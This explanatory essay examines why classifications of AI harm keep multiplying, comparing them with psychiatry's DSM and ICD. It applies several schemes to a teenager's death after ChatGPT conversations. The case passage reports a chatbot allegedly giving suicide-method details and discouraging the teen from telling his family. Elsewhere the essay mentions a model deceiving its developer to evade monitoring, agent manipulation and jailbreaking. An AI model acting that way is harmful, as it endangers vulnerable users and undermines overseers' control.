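# Why classifications of AI harm keep multiplying, and what would make a shared one reliable

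## What AI harm classifications are for, and why psychiatry is a useful comparison

A classification, or taxonomy, of AI harms is a set of named categories with a rule for placing cases in them. The cases are events in which an artificial intelligence system has harmed, or could harm, people, property or the environment, such as a false face match leading to a wrongful arrest or a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager. Dozens of companies, universities, governments and charities have published such classifications, which they use to count past harms and to decide what to test, report or forbid.

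The categories rarely match, so when two organisations each publish a figure for "privacy" harms, readers may not be able to tell whether the figures cover the same thing. This problem arises even when the figures come from a single archive. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly news articles, that volunteers submit and editors sort. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page, a language model then sorts those reports into the tracker's own categories. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's export of June 2026, in which 112 of 1,498 incidents are under "privacy and security". But the export also includes a severity rating for privacy harm for every incident, whatever its category, so counting the serious privacy ratings would give a second total from the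 same file. The database's editors used another grouping in their review of cases added between May and July 2026, counting 12 cases under a heading that combined privacy with identity, reputation and non-fraud misuse of synthetic media (AI Incident Database, 2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, classifies cases differently again in a monitor it runs from news reports. In November 2026 it listed a case from a school in Bologna, where someone had used AI to turn photographs of female students into pornography. The entry lists "privacy & data governance" as a principle at stake, but its harm types are psychological, reputational and human rights. Whether this counts as a privacy case therefore depends on whether one uses the principle or the harm types.

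The disagreement over "manipulation" is about what has to happen before a case is counted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as harmful in itself because it bypasses a person's reasoning even when the person is not swayed. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In the study's nine experiments, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. This gives little reason to expect that a count made under one definition could be converted into a count under the other.

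Total incident counts also differ widely between sources. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, plus 5,312 hazards. Much of the gap comes from how each source builds its entries. The OECD has language models sort clusters of news stories, and a story that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general trend pieces, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database gave 12 matches for the same year, but a few of them described whole populations of users, and the 12 together represented an estimated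 10,014 to 110,025 instances.

### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

Some of this confusion comes from four terms. A *harm* is damage or loss that has happened to a person, a group, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. *Risk* is the possibility of a harm, which people usually judge by its likelihood and severity. An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to harm or, under some definitions, nearly did.

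Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients, and the software gives no warning when data are missing. The lack of a warning is a hazard. The risk combines how likely a very sick patient is to go to the back of the queue with how bad that would be. If a patient dies waiting, the death is the harm, and the event that someone records in a database is the incident.

Published lists mix these together. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) points to a Microsoft taxonomy that classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and to a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that lists "security breaches" beside monetary loss and reputational damage. If one list treated "inadequate fail-safes", "security breaches" and "monetary loss" as equal entries, a single break-in at a badly protected bank could count three times. A system with inadequate fail-safes that had never hurt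 anyone would also count as much as a customer who lost her savings. The mistake is easy to make, and *Risks vs. Harms* itself defines risks as negative impacts that "will occur", when the word usually means impacts that could occur.

The OECD tried to settle the terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The paper uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it, though its annex uses "harm" to cover both. Definitions still differ on near misses: a self-driving car that stops just short of a pedestrian is a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident under the AI Incident Database's, which includes near harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of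 an AI incident as of July 2025, and statutes have since added narrower definitions.

Researchers who pool the databases have to decide how to handle these differences. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries from three repositories into one corpus, while acknowledging that the three define harm, risk and incident differently. Later that year, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used the same three repositories, but first screened the OECD's entries for harm that had actually occurred and then merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents, fewer than in the first corpus even though the sources had grown in the meantime.

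### Who uses a classification

Developers, the companies that build AI systems, need categories that identify something they can change. They also need to know whether a product has become more dangerous or is just being used more. For self-driving vehicles, the US road safety regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven more than tripled, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The mileage is a rough extrapolation, but the crash counts are comparable because a federal order specifies which crashes companies must report. Few other kinds of AI harm are covered by a similar requirement.

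Evaluators often test models before release, when no harm has happened yet, and causing any would be unethical. They therefore need categories they can observe in a model's behaviour. This is a large part of why Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative tactics as well as their effects. Some of the safety testers Mengesha and colleagues interviewed had little direct use for incident trends, because model capabilities and release dates drive their work.

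An incident database needs a rule for what gets in, and categories that an outsider can apply from a newspaper article. Regulators need categories with practical consequences. Under the EU AI Act, for example, choosing an incident's category also sets the deadline for a company to report it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

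These needs conflict, but they also overlap. The 42 practitioners Mengesha and colleagues interviewed, from banks to government safety institutes, broadly wanted to know which harms are growing. In a follow-up survey, 42 of 44 respondents said they would use such results if they could trust them. Most of those respondents had already discussed the project with its authors, so the figure probably overstates demand. Still, nobody can tell whether a harm is growing unless its category stays the same from year to year.

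### Nosology, the DSM and the ICD

Doctors have worked on this problem for centuries. *Nosology* is the classification of diseases and disorders, and the study of how to classify them. One of its long-running disputes is whether to sort diseases by observable symptoms, as the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham did, or by underlying causes, the approach of the nineteenth-century German pathologist Rudolf Virchow. *M-CARE* (2026), a scheme for reporting faulty behaviour in AI models, recounts this history and follows Virchow. It treats the AI model as the patient, but someone classifying harms to people doesn't need that idea and can borrow medicine's methods without its vocabulary of illness.

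The American Psychiatric Association has published the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) since 1952. The third edition, published in 1980, was the turning point. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025), psychiatry had relied on psychodynamic theory, which looks for the causes of disorders in unconscious conflict, and diagnosis had become imprecise. The task force behind the third edition wrote lists of criteria that a case must meet and left supposed causes out of them. For a diagnosis of major depressive disorder in the fifth edition, for example, a patient must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest.

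The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), now in its eleventh revision, is the World Health Organization's (WHO) counterpart to the DSM for the whole of medicine. WHO's *Classifications and terminologies* page lists the users of its family of classifications, of which the ICD is the best known: governments that allocate resources, hospitals that count health problems, insurers that send bills, and researchers who work across borders. WHO's member states govern the ICD, whereas the DSM belongs to a professional society. The ICD also has to serve people who will never meet the patient, which makes it closer than the DSM to what an AI incident database needs.

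### Agreement on a label is not enough

*Reliability* is how much people agree when they classify the same cases independently. *Validity* is how well a category picks out something real or useful, beyond people's agreement on its label. If two people sorted a thousand AI incidents by the weekday of the first news report, they would agree on practically every case and score close to 1 on kappa, a common measure of agreement, but their categories would not help anyone prevent the next incident. It is as common for a category to have the opposite problem, where it may be valid but is unreliable. "Loss of human dignity" may name something very important, but if two coders cannot agree on which cases belong there, the number of cases counted under it will depend mostly on who did the coding.

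Psychiatry has faced the first problem. According to Montero-Espinoza, the DSM made diagnosis more reliable, but validity lagged behind. For example, a diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations that qualify, and two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. The boundaries between disorders are also weak, and about 45% of diagnosed patients meet the criteria for more than one.

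The task force knew that validity mattered and expected it to follow. A 1970 article by Eli Robins and Samuel Guze had proposed testing whether a disorder runs in families, takes a typical course, responds to the same treatment across patients, and is supported by laboratory findings. The manual became popular faster than that work progressed. Researchers came to treat the categories as distinct diseases, and Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the result an "epistemic prison" because the labels determined which questions anyone could study. The tests translate fairly well to AI. They would check whether the incidents in a category share a mechanism and whether the same fix reduces them, which high agreement between coders does not show.

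AI research has begun to run into the same problem. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), four language models judged which rules an automatic checker could verify. They agreed poorly on regulatory text and better on rules for AI agents, but on the agent rules they also made the same mistakes. The precision of their unanimous verdicts there was 83%, compared with 97–99% on clear cases. The paper explicitly compares this to the DSM.

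A category of doubtful validity can still be useful. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) considers whether "AI psychosis", psychotic symptoms linked to heavy chatbot use, should be a separate diagnosis. Part of its case is that with a recognised label, health authorities could start logging cases much as they log the side effects of drugs, even while psychiatrists argue over whether the condition is distinct.

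### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is strongest on causes. The causes of mental disorders are largely unknown, so psychiatrists classify them by what patients report and do. People who record AI incidents often don't know the causes either. One of the taxonomies that Sidhu and colleagues review has coders mark each technical cause as either "known" or "potential", an acknowledgement that they are often guessing. But while psychiatrists lack the science to identify causes, outside coders frequently lack only access to evidence, since the company may hold logs that would settle the matter. Better reporting could therefore move AI classification towards causes sooner than psychiatry has managed.

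The comparison with psychiatry also holds for consequences. A medical code can determine whether an insurer pays. An AI category can trigger a legal deadline, as it does under EU rules, or publicly link a company to a death, so people have reasons to prefer one label over another. Pownall and Kanayama argue that companies talk about "risk" to draw attention away from damage already done. They don't measure this, and Pownall may have a stake in the argument as someone who runs a repository of AI incidents. But the incentive is clear, and any classification with consequences has to withstand it.

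Classifying AI incidents differs in serious ways from diagnosing psychiatric patients. A diagnosis describes the condition of a patient, whom a second clinician can interview the next day. An AI incident is an event, usually over by the time anyone classifies it, and its boundaries are unclear. Sidhu and colleagues ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether the same failure in many deployments is one incident or many, but nobody has a settled answer. The WHO's ICD is a better guide here than the DSM because it also covers injuries and their external causes, which are events too.

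AI also changes faster than the conditions psychiatry classifies. Depression in 2026 is recognisably what it was in 1980. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most AI incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy built around the techniques that preceded the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Categories of damage, such as injury or financial loss, should go out of date more slowly than categories of technology, though new products will strain those as well.

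The hardest difference from psychiatry is that many AI harms have no single victim to examine. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No one person has the means to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the company eventually replaces the system before anyone has named the pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar gap in securities filings, which disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of "social system harms", such as damage to democratic processes or the supply of reliable information. Their explanation is that when a harm affects everyone, no particular person can hold the company to account. The filings fit this explanation but cannot prove it. Psychiatry offers little help with such cases because its method begins with an individual patient. Epidemiology offers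 more, and Mengesha and colleagues borrow from it to estimate how many people are exposed to a system and how often harm follows, using surveys and platform data where no individual case would reach the press.

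## Why new lists keep appearing

The fullest count of AI risk lists is in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 74 documents that each propose a general classification of AI risks, and put their 1,725 categories in a public database.

The search began in April 2024 with an index of academic literature and seven preprint servers, which host papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Following citations and asking experts for suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices put the records most likely to be relevant first, and the reviewers stopped after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations, many from experts and people who had written existing lists, brought in another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

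All but five of the 74 lists in the MIT AI Risk Repository (93%) appeared after 2020. But the Repository's growth overstates how fast new lists are appearing, because its editors are still finding older ones. Its *Repository Update* (2025) added nine documents, only four of which dated from that year. The total of 74 is itself too low, because the reviewers left out lists confined to one sector, place or type of risk, and lists in languages other than English. They also left out papers that only used someone else's list, so the Repository can't show how often researchers reuse a classification instead of writing one.

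None of the 74 lists covers all 24 subdomains into which Slattery and colleagues divide AI risks in the Repository. The average list covers 8, the narrowest 1 and the broadest 20. More than three-quarters of the documents discuss failures of AI systems, but only 7% cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. Few explain how their authors would revise them, so someone who finds a gap usually has no procedure for getting it filled and may well write a new list.

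### One classification by cause, another by domain

Slattery and colleagues found that existing lists classified risks in two different ways, by how a risk comes about and by what kind of damage it does. The researchers could not fit both into one scheme, so they made two.

The Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed. Each question has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain counts as human, intentional and post-deployment.

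The Domain Taxonomy has seven broad headings, which contain the 24 subdomains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The fake news could go under either misinformation or malicious use. In such cases the coders chose the single most relevant heading.

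The team based one taxonomy on Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme of pathways to dangerous AI and the other on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. For each, they sorted risks into the published categories, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the relevant risks fit. They could place 86% of the 1,725 entries by cause and 87% by domain. Most of the rest were too vague or were not risks under the team's definition. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would place the entries the same way.

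AI systems are the stated cause in 42% of the entries, and humans in 38%. Only 13% of the entries concern the period before release, while 62% concern the period after it. These percentages measure how often authors mention each kind of harm, not how often it happens, since a risk that appears in twenty lists is counted twenty times.

### One word for two risks, two words for one

When many people label the same subject independently, their lists invite two mistakes that psychologists call the "jingle" and "jangle" fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they differ because their names do. Slattery and colleagues give "privacy" as an example of the first. In one list it refers to the risk that a model leaks sensitive information from its training data, and in another it means freedom from government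 surveillance, so a company could solve the first problem completely without addressing the second.

Lists can also use the same heading but cover different things under it. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared the rules that AI developers set for their users. "Harassment" was a common heading. Across all the policies it covered 11 specific behaviours, from bullying to publishing someone's private details, but no company's policy covered more than six.

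Jangles, or different names for the same thing, are easy to produce. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) had a language model label 100 mentions of AI risk in company annual reports without giving it a set of categories. The model produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes. These labels came from one model on one day, so they are only an analogy for how rival organisations name risks over several years. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the Repository's 1,725 entries are 1,725 different risks.

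### Different purposes

The best-supported explanation for why new lists keep appearing is that people want them for different jobs. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe a scheme that their auditing firm, Eticas, built for testing AI systems. They split a category whenever it would need two different test methods, and merge two categories that an auditor would always test together. These rules make sense for auditors but would be odd for a regulator or a journalist.

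Other groups find the general lists too coarse. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) argues that, for children, a heading such as "exposure to hazardous content" does not separate out grooming or the case of a child who appears in a synthetic sexual image without ever having used the system. Research communities also differ, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) needed one list of risks for research on AI ethics and another for research on AI safety.

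*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a specialised list works better, using a new taxonomy of the risks of AI agents at work. Agents are systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with limited supervision. In the study, 26 workers each sorted five risks using three taxonomies: the new one, an earlier one for generative AI, and the Repository's domains. When they used the Repository's domains, 52% of their answers fell in "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". An employer learns little from such a broad category about what might happen to staff or patients.

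The case for the new list over the generative AI one was much weaker. Workers rated the new list 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use and the older one 5.46, and they successfully classified 97.7% of risks with the new list and 96.2% with the older one. Some of the test risks came from the same language-model process that had supplied most of the material for the new list, which probably helped it. La Malfa and colleagues had also built the new list by extending the generative AI one.

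A new purpose doesn't always require a new list. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers document, the risks that researchers discuss and the harms that reach the news, and it sorts all three using two existing taxonomies, the Repository's and one from Google DeepMind. So although different purposes explain why categories differ, they don't fully explain why so many authors create new lists.

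### New technology

AI agents are a current example of technology changing faster than the lists. Galdon Clavell and colleagues estimate that agents became a common way of deploying AI within about eighteen months, while laws and standards take years to negotiate. Every binding framework they compared was complete before or as agents arrived. La Malfa and colleagues checked ten earlier classifications and found that only two fully covered manipulation by the agent itself. The other eight either treated deception as something people do with AI or did not cover it. The documents added to the Repository in December 2025 include separate lists for chatbots, robots and AI systems that run scientific experiments.

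Many of the harms listed for a new technology are old. La Malfa and colleagues used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios from descriptions of real job tasks. Manipulation by agents accounted for 8 of them. The second-largest category, at 21%, was the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, which automation researchers were already warning about in 1983. Because a language model generated the scenarios, these shares don't show how often each harm actually occurs, but they do suggest that a list of risks from agents need not consist mostly of risks unique to agents.

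Existing lists can also take in new technology. Eticas added agents as a provisional category in one version of its taxonomy and made the category permanent in the next. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a taxonomy from Reddit discussions and includes a category for "prompt injection and jailbreaking", which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. The paper matches that category to the Repository's existing subdomain on security attacks. New technology therefore explains new categories well, but it is a weaker explanation for whole new lists.

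### Laws that need their own definitions

A legal definition determines who must do what, so a company can't swap one for another it finds clearer. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires harm to have happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses the term "critical safety incident", which can cover events before anyone is hurt. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A database built for one of these laws would miss cases that the other covers.

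Company lists appear to follow the law. *AIR 2024* compared China's rules for generative AI services with the usage policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, and found that each policy covered more than 90% of the risk categories in the rules. Four categories, including "disrupting social order", appeared only in these two companies' policies. Two companies are a small sample, but regulation is the most likely reason for the close match.

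There is a lot of law to follow. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, had mapped more than 1,000 documents on AI governance by April 2026. Even a single law can create a lot of work for authors. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes building two vocabularies for the EU Act while its text went through seven versions.

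Lawmakers can adopt each other's definitions, though. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set its own threshold for a safety incident of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the final version uses California's definition. Legal requirements also cannot be the direct cause of most lists in the Repository, because 59 of its 74 documents are journal articles, preprints or conference papers that no statute required.

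### Credit, cost and the lack of an owner

Academic credit may account for some of those papers, because a new taxonomy is easier to present as a publishable contribution than an application of an old one. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) is consistent with this explanation. It states that no systematic or agreed list of harms exists, then introduces one with more than 66 types. It describes most existing schemes as having roughly one level, although *AIR 2024* had appeared about a year and a half earlier with four levels and 314 categories.

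This explanation is plausible but untested. Khan and Prithula may have found the other schemes inadequate, and their grounding of a taxonomy in eleven ethical theories is unusual. Testing the explanation would require comparing how journals and conferences treat papers that reuse a taxonomy with how they treat papers that invent one. The Repository can't be used for this because its reviewers excluded papers that reuse a taxonomy.

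The ease of making a list is also only a plausible explanation. Of the 74 documents, 26 are preprints, which authors can post without waiting for peer review, and language models now make it easy to generate and sort thousands of example risks. But some lists took a great deal of work. The *AIR 2024* team read 24 policies line by line and refused to use language models for the sorting because they feared the models would invent content. Most of the lists in the Repository's first version also date from before language models could do much of this work well.

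Keeping a list up to date takes more sustained support than publishing it. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), the editors planned an update for each quarter of 2025, but the project's history shows only two, in April and December. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the work depends on continued institutional support and promise to label the database a static archive if that support ends.

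This points to the last candidate, that nobody owns a general AI risk list. No organisation has the standing to accept amendments to one, settle disputes about it and retire old versions. The shortage of revision procedures fits this explanation, and so does what happened to the two vocabularies for the EU Act. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, already maintained a vocabulary for data protection. Golpayegani and colleagues proposed adding theirs to it, and the group agreed on how to do so. This one case doesn't prove that an owner would slow the multiplication elsewhere, but it shows that authors will sometimes give up a separate list when they can add its contents to one that is already maintained.

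### Attempts to unify the lists

Several of the lists were attempts to reduce the number of lists. *AIR 2024* aimed to build a "unified" taxonomy from eight government policies, from the EU, the United States and China, and sixteen policies from nine companies. It groups 314 specific risks into 45 categories, which it groups into 16 broader ones and then 4. The taxonomy proved useful as the basis for *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of safety tests for AI models. It also showed common ground between governments, although *AIR 2024* gives the number of categories shared by all three jurisdictions as seven and then lists ten.

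But the other lists remained. In 2026, La Malfa and colleagues surveyed ten existing classifications, including *AIR 2024* and the Repository, and used the survey to justify another taxonomy. The Repository's team had hoped to reduce duplication, but they also added two taxonomies to the 74 documents they had collected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which hosts the Repository, reports that companies now use its work to build their own risk taxonomies.

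The clearest case is Eticas, where Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite the 74 lists as evidence of a fragmented field and then present their own, with 10 categories and 70 subcategories linked to 18 other frameworks. They don't expect their list to replace the others, and argue that research, policy and auditing need different schemes. They also have a commercial reason to keep a separate list. Eticas publishes 32 of the subcategories under a free licence but keeps private most of its testing method, which is the part that practitioners supply.

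Eticas found an exact match for leaks of personal data in four other frameworks, so an auditor's finding under one name can count under the others. It recorded ten links for worse outcomes among protected groups, but no exact match. The older categories stay in use in both cases because whoever writes a unifying list can map other people's categories but cannot withdraw them.

### American psychiatry before 1952

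Something similar happened in American psychiatry. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) reports that by the 1950s five separate "official" systems were in use, one each in the asylums, the Army, the Navy, the Veterans Administration and the prisons.

A national standard had already been attempted. *Origins of DSM-I*, a history of the period, traces the first official classification, of 1918, to the need for hospital data and the demands of the Census Bureau. The manual listed 21 disorders, 19 of them psychotic, and went through ten editions by 1942. Surís and colleagues report that American psychiatrists largely ignored it. It had an official purpose and was regularly revised, but it was designed for counting patients in institutions, which was of little use to most psychiatrists.

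During the Second World War, military psychiatrists had to record a diagnosis for everyone they saw, including soldiers with fairly minor problems. According to the foreword to the American Psychiatric Association's 1952 *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the hospital terminology had not been designed for about 90% of these cases. The War Department issued its own system in 1943. Navy Medicine, the US Navy's medical service, reports that by the end of the war federal agencies were using that system alongside a revised standard nomenclature and a third list from the Veterans Administration. Here too, different purposes had produced different lists, and neither academic incentives nor cheap publishing is needed to explain them.

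The Association based the first DSM on the Veterans Administration's system and sent drafts to 520 psychiatrists, of whom 241 replied. The manual addressed the problem of five competing official standards by giving all American psychiatric institutions a single reference, which the Association was responsible for revising. It did not resolve the split between national and international standards. *Efforts to Describe Mental Illnesses Continue to Make Progress* (Psychiatric News, 2019) recounts that the DSM began as a variant of the sixth ICD. In 1968 the Association issued a second edition, partly to bring the two closer together again.

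A common manual did not make psychiatrists diagnose alike either. Researchers in a 1970 study examined why New York hospitals admitted so many more patients with schizophrenia than London hospitals, which reported more manic-depressive illness. Using interviews, videotapes and case records, they traced the gap to inconsistent diagnosis. Many of the New York patients with schizophrenia would have been diagnosed with manic-depressive illness in London, so the jingle problem persisted despite the shared manual.

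New lists kept appearing in psychiatry as well. In the 1970s researchers in St. Louis published their own diagnostic criteria, and Robert Spitzer, a New York psychiatrist, based a longer set on them. Spitzer then led the work on the DSM's third edition and built both sets into it. The World Health Organization adjusted the ninth ICD to match. People still wrote rival classifications even though the DSM had an owner, but the American Psychiatric Association, as that owner, could absorb the better ones. People working on EU compliance have something similar in the web consortium's vocabulary, but most people who write AI risk lists have no equivalent.

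## What the main schemes classify, shown on one case

Comparing the headings of two classifications doesn't show whether they agree about a real event. The death of Adam Raine is a useful test because so much about it is public. He was a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), he reportedly began using it in late 2024, was discussing suicide with it by January and attempted suicide more than once in March. Transcripts reportedly show the chatbot responding with sympathy, but also giving details of methods and at times discouraging him from telling his family.

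His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Fortune (2025) reported the allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of the user's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used it. This dispute affects classification because the schemes require different amounts of proof about cause.

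The AI Incident Database has classified the case only under the MIT taxonomies, where it was automatically labeled "overreliance and unsafe use". The database also hosts the CSET and Goals, Methods and Failures schemes, but the case's labels under those two can only be inferred from their published definitions.

### Harm: the CSET framework

CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, developed its AI Harm Framework after its staff spent a year annotating about 100 incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity, the harm or potential harm it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

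The harmed entity can be defined narrowly or broadly. The AI Incident Database lists nine allegedly harmed parties for this death, from Adam Raine and his family to "chatbot users" in general. CSET lets each organisation that adopts its framework decide whether to count only named entities. Raine qualifies either way, but "chatbot users" qualify only if the organisation also counts unnamed entities.

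The coder then decides whether the harm is tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is something a third party can observe and verify, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. Intangible harm includes psychological harm, discrimination and loss of privacy. Raine's death is a tangible harm to physical health or safety. Hoffmann and Frase report that death was the harm their annotators identified most consistently.

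His distress in the months before is harder to record. The version of the framework that CSET made for the AI Incident Database covers only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, differential treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that psychological harm matters, but leave it for possible future editions. If Raine had lived through the same conversations without physical injury, this version might have had no category for the most serious harm he suffered.

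The direct link is the hardest part to apply. The AI's behaviour must have been necessary for the harm, though it need not be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase count a 2018 crash in Arizona as an AI harm because a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its software struggled to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian. They exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check.

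For Raine, the same test requires a coder to decide whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently, which is close to what his parents and OpenAI are arguing about in court. A careful coder working from news reports can't settle that, and could say at most that the death is a tangible harm event if the causal link holds.

CSET also separates a harm "event", in which harm definitely occurred, from an "issue", in which it reasonably could have. A near miss is an issue in which harm was imminent and only luck or an unusual intervention prevented it. In the database version, any physical injury, even scraped skin, is enough for an event, so a March attempt that left a mark would be an event, while one that somebody interrupted in time would be a near miss.

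### Harm again: the OECD's incidents

The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four groups of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
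- harm to property, communities or the environment

Raine's death belongs in the first group. The word "indirectly" also makes the case easier to include than under CSET's rule, because a coder does not have to show that Raine would otherwise have lived.

The OECD's monitor did include it. The entry, OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), lists physical harm (death) and psychological harm. In its machine-written explanation, the event fits the definition because the lawsuit "alleges" that ChatGPT contributed. The definition does not mention allegations, so the software was applying something close to the AI Incident Database's rule, which explicitly covers "an alleged harm or near harm event".

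The monitor has a second entry for the same death, OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), from when his mother was campaigning for new legislation. Both entries list the same harm types, but the first puts the case under consumer services and healthcare, and the second under media, social platforms and marketing. The first lists five principles at stake, including human rights and wellbeing, while the second lists only safety and accountability. The second explanation also drops the word "alleges" and states that ChatGPT's use "directly led" to the death, although OpenAI had denied in court, between the two entries, that it caused the death.

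Lawsuits could add to this double counting. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI was facing 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits, with shared lawyers and long identical passages, that state attorneys general announced on one day in October. A database that opened an entry for every lawsuit would gain eight incidents that day without any new harm. The AI Incident Database groups cases with the same causes, harms and system as an earlier one under the first, as "variants". Even so, it lists the death of a 23-year-old ChatGPT user in Texas as a separate incident.

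The OECD also has terms for more severe incidents and hazards. techUK, a British technology trade association, quotes its definition of a "serious AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to a "serious AI incident or AI disaster". But the monitor's first entry gives the severity of Raine's death only as "AI incident", so a search by severity would not separate it from a much milder case.

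In 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own policies and laws. The framework keeps the OECD's earlier definition of an incident, so it would not change whether Raine's death counts as one. It standardises what a report about the death should contain, rather than how the death is categorised.

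### Causes: Goals, Methods and Failures

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor present the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF), which is designed to record the technical reasons an AI system went wrong and has no category for death. An annotator records what the system was for, how it works and which technical fault led to the harm, and links each label to a passage in the source reports. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a label is "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is probably right.

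The first two labels for Raine's case are easy to assign. The goal is "chatbot", one of the scheme's most common tags, and the method is "transformer", which is what the T in GPT-4o stands for. Both labels would be marked "known".

The failure is much harder to identify from outside. The OECD monitor's explanation of one news article mentions a failure to maintain safety in long conversations. If that is right, an annotator might choose "generalization failure", meaning that a system performs badly in conditions unlike those it was built or tested for. But OpenAI holds most of the evidence, so the annotator could only mark this label "potential".

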